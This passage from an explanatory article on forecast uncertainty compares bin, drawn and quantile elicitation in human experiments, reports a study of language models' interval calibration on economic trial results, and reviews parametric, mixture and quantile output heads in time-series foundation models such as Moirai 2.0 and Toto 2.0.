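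The two sets of results are compatible. A planner who needs a 90% interval benefits from better coverage whatever caused it, but shouldn't assume that filling in bins made the forecasters less overconfident. The planner's choice of bins can also affect the answer. In the Washington experiment, people given twenty bins used more of them than people given ten, but their intervals were still narrower. Bins can therefore add probabilities that the forecaster doesn't hold, much as a distribution family chosen for convenience can.

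### Drawing a distribution

These experiments compared each forecast with a single true value, which shows whether an interval contained that value but not whether the rest of the distribution was right. Other researchers tested the whole shape by giving 619 adults online a distribution to learn. They showed participants a rapid sequence of 100 whole numbers between 1 and 10, then asked what another 100 draws from the same source would look like. Some participants answered by placing 100 virtual balls in ten columns. Others stated seven points of the distribution, including the median and the extremes, or answered direct questions about the mean or a range.

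| Result for the seven points | Drawn | Stated |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.94 | 2.09 |
| Exactly right | 49% | 26% |
| Wrong by 3 or more | 11% | 33% |

The 80% ranges taken from the drawings contained 82% of the distribution on average, while those taken from stated quantiles contained only 48%. Asking directly for the two ends of the range produced ranges that contained at most 65%, even after the researchers removed answers in an impossible order.

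Part of the problem was that people found the quantile questions confusing. About 60% of those who answered them put a lower quantile above a higher one. When the researchers kept only the answers in a valid order, the average individual error was still 26% larger than for the drawings, but the group's average answers were as accurate as the average drawings. A project that combines many forecasts may therefore gain less from drawings than one that relies on a single person.

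The participants had just seen 100 examples and knew the full range of possible values, so the experiment tested how well they could report a distribution they had already seen. Someone forecasting next year's demand also has to work out the distribution, and may not know what range of values the columns should cover.

The experiments with bins and drawings are good evidence against asking people only for an interval. They aren't evidence for parametric distributions, because nobody had to choose a family or its parameters. Someone who fills in ten bins makes nine free choices, since the total fixes the last one, while a normal curve allows only two. Bins can also describe a lopsided distribution or one with two peaks. An analyst can still fit a family to the bins afterwards, and will have enough points to see when it fits badly.

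### Intervals from language models

Language models can produce much better intervals than the people in these experiments did, at least on one difficult task. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave six models the published plans of economic studies, most of them randomised trials, and asked them to forecast the results. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers that appeared in 2026. Vivalt tested each model without internet access and only on papers released after its knowledge cutoff, to reduce the chance that it had already seen the answers.

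The prompts asked for a mean and several quantiles. The 10% and 90% quantiles form an 80% interval, which was meant to allow for both sampling error in the study and uncertainty about the treatment's true effect. It is therefore a prediction interval for the published estimate.

Coverage was between 74.7% and 82.9% for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. It was 65.3% for the oldest model, GPT-5.1, the only one whose coverage differed significantly from 80%. The models' errors also tended to be larger when their intervals were wider, so the widths helped indicate which results were hard to predict.

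The study shows that producing an interval, instead of judging one, doesn't always lead to severe overconfidence. But with only 21 to 36 papers per model, it could easily miss a moderate shortfall in coverage. It also can't establish that language models are better calibrated than people in general, because no people answered the same questions.

If a policymaker picked the top 10% of treatment results by their 90% quantile instead of their mean, between 21% and 40% of the selections would change, depending on the model. Choosing by quantile isn't necessarily better, because a high upper quantile can reflect a noisy study as well as a treatment that might work very well.

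Vivalt also tried prompting the models to use relevant literature as a reference class and, separately, to consider a mixture of scenarios. Neither prompt changed the results much. The form of the answer stayed the same in both, so the results don't show whether a language model would do better with bins or a named family.

### Parametric and quantile outputs in time-series models

Researchers can test the form of a forecast more cleanly in time-series foundation models. A large network, the backbone, turns past values into an internal representation. A much smaller output head turns that representation into a forecast, and researchers can change the head without changing the backbone.

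A parametric head outputs the parameters of a distribution for each future date, such as the mean and standard deviation of a normal curve. Training adjusts the network to give higher density to the values that occurred. A mixture head outputs the parameters of several distributions for each date, along with each one's weight in the mixture.

A quantile head outputs quantiles directly, often nine of them from 10% to 90%, and learns by minimising the pinball loss. If the quantiles cross, Toto 2.0, a model from the software company Datadog, sorts them.

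Several developers have moved from parametric heads to quantiles. *Toto 2.0* (2026) explains that the previous version used a mixture of Student-t distributions, which worked well at first but became numerically unstable as the model grew and could fail when predictions approached zero. These are good engineering reasons for changing the head, but they don't show that the mixture described uncertainty badly when training went well.

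### From Moirai to Moirai 2.0

Salesforce's Moirai models also switched from mixture distributions to quantiles. An intermediate version, described in *Moirai-MoE* (2024), still predicted a mixture distribution. In *Moirai 2.0*, Liu, Aksu and colleagues (2025) replaced it with nine quantiles because they had found mixtures less effective in practice and harder to train. The new model is thirty times smaller than the largest version of the original, runs twice as fast, and forecasts more accurately.

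The improvement can't all come from the quantiles, because Liu and colleagues also changed much else. They trained the new model on a new collection of 36 million series. They also replaced the backbone with one that learns from almost every segment of a training series, while the original learned from only about 15% of the segments.

When Liu and colleagues tested their changes separately, the new backbone and a new way of extending forecasts contributed most. To forecast further ahead, the model continues the series from each of its nine quantiles. This gives 9 × 9 = 81 possible values for the next step, which the model reduces to nine quantiles before repeating. Continuing only from the median would discard most of the uncertainty.

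This procedure starts from quantiles, so some of its benefit depends on having a quantile head. But a model with a mixture head can also carry uncertainty forward by drawing random values and continuing the forecast from each. The comparison between the two Moirai models is therefore poor evidence that quantiles describe uncertainty better than a mixture.

### Changing only the output head

Adler, Chang and colleagues come much closer to isolating the effect of the head in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025). They took the backbones of five foundation models, including Moirai 2.0, and trained several new heads for each on the same data. They then tested the forecasts on six datasets, ranging from blood glucose readings to patents.

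The main measure is calibration error, which compares each quantile's level with the share of outcomes at or below that quantile. If 14% of outcomes fall at or below the 10% quantiles, the error at that level is 4 percentage points. The calibration error is the average of these errors at the nine levels from 10% to 90%. With their original quantile heads, the foundation models had calibration errors near or below 5 points on every dataset except patents.

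Quantile, Student-t and mixture heads were about equally well calibrated, while the normal head was clearly worse. The Student-t and mixture heads matched the quantile head even though the backbones were originally trained with quantile heads, which might have given quantiles an advantage. This resembles the result from the M5 sales data, where an unsuitable family did much more harm than the choice between a suitable family and direct quantiles.

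*Heads, Not Backbones* (2026) tested forecasts of financial returns, which have heavy tails. It combined four backbones with three heads: a point forecast, a single normal curve and a mixture of four normals. The choice of head mattered more than the choice of backbone. On one backbone, varying the number of normals in the mixture from two to eight made almost no difference. The results support flexible families over a single normal curve, but the paper didn't test a quantile head, so they don't show how flexible families compare with quantiles.

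Heads that are equally well calibrated between the 10% and 90% quantiles can still differ in usefulness. A model that outputs only the nine quantiles from 10% to 90% can't provide a 90% equal-tailed interval. A Student-t or mixture head gives quantiles at any level, although those in the far tail depend heavily on the chosen family.

*Aurora-X* (2026) describes a quantile head that isn't limited to a fixed list of levels. The user can request any level between 0 and 1, and the model trains on levels drawn at random. Only about 1% of those draws are above the 99% level, and few outcomes are extreme enough to correct the model there. So although the model can output a 99.9% quantile, it has had little data from which to learn where that quantile should be.
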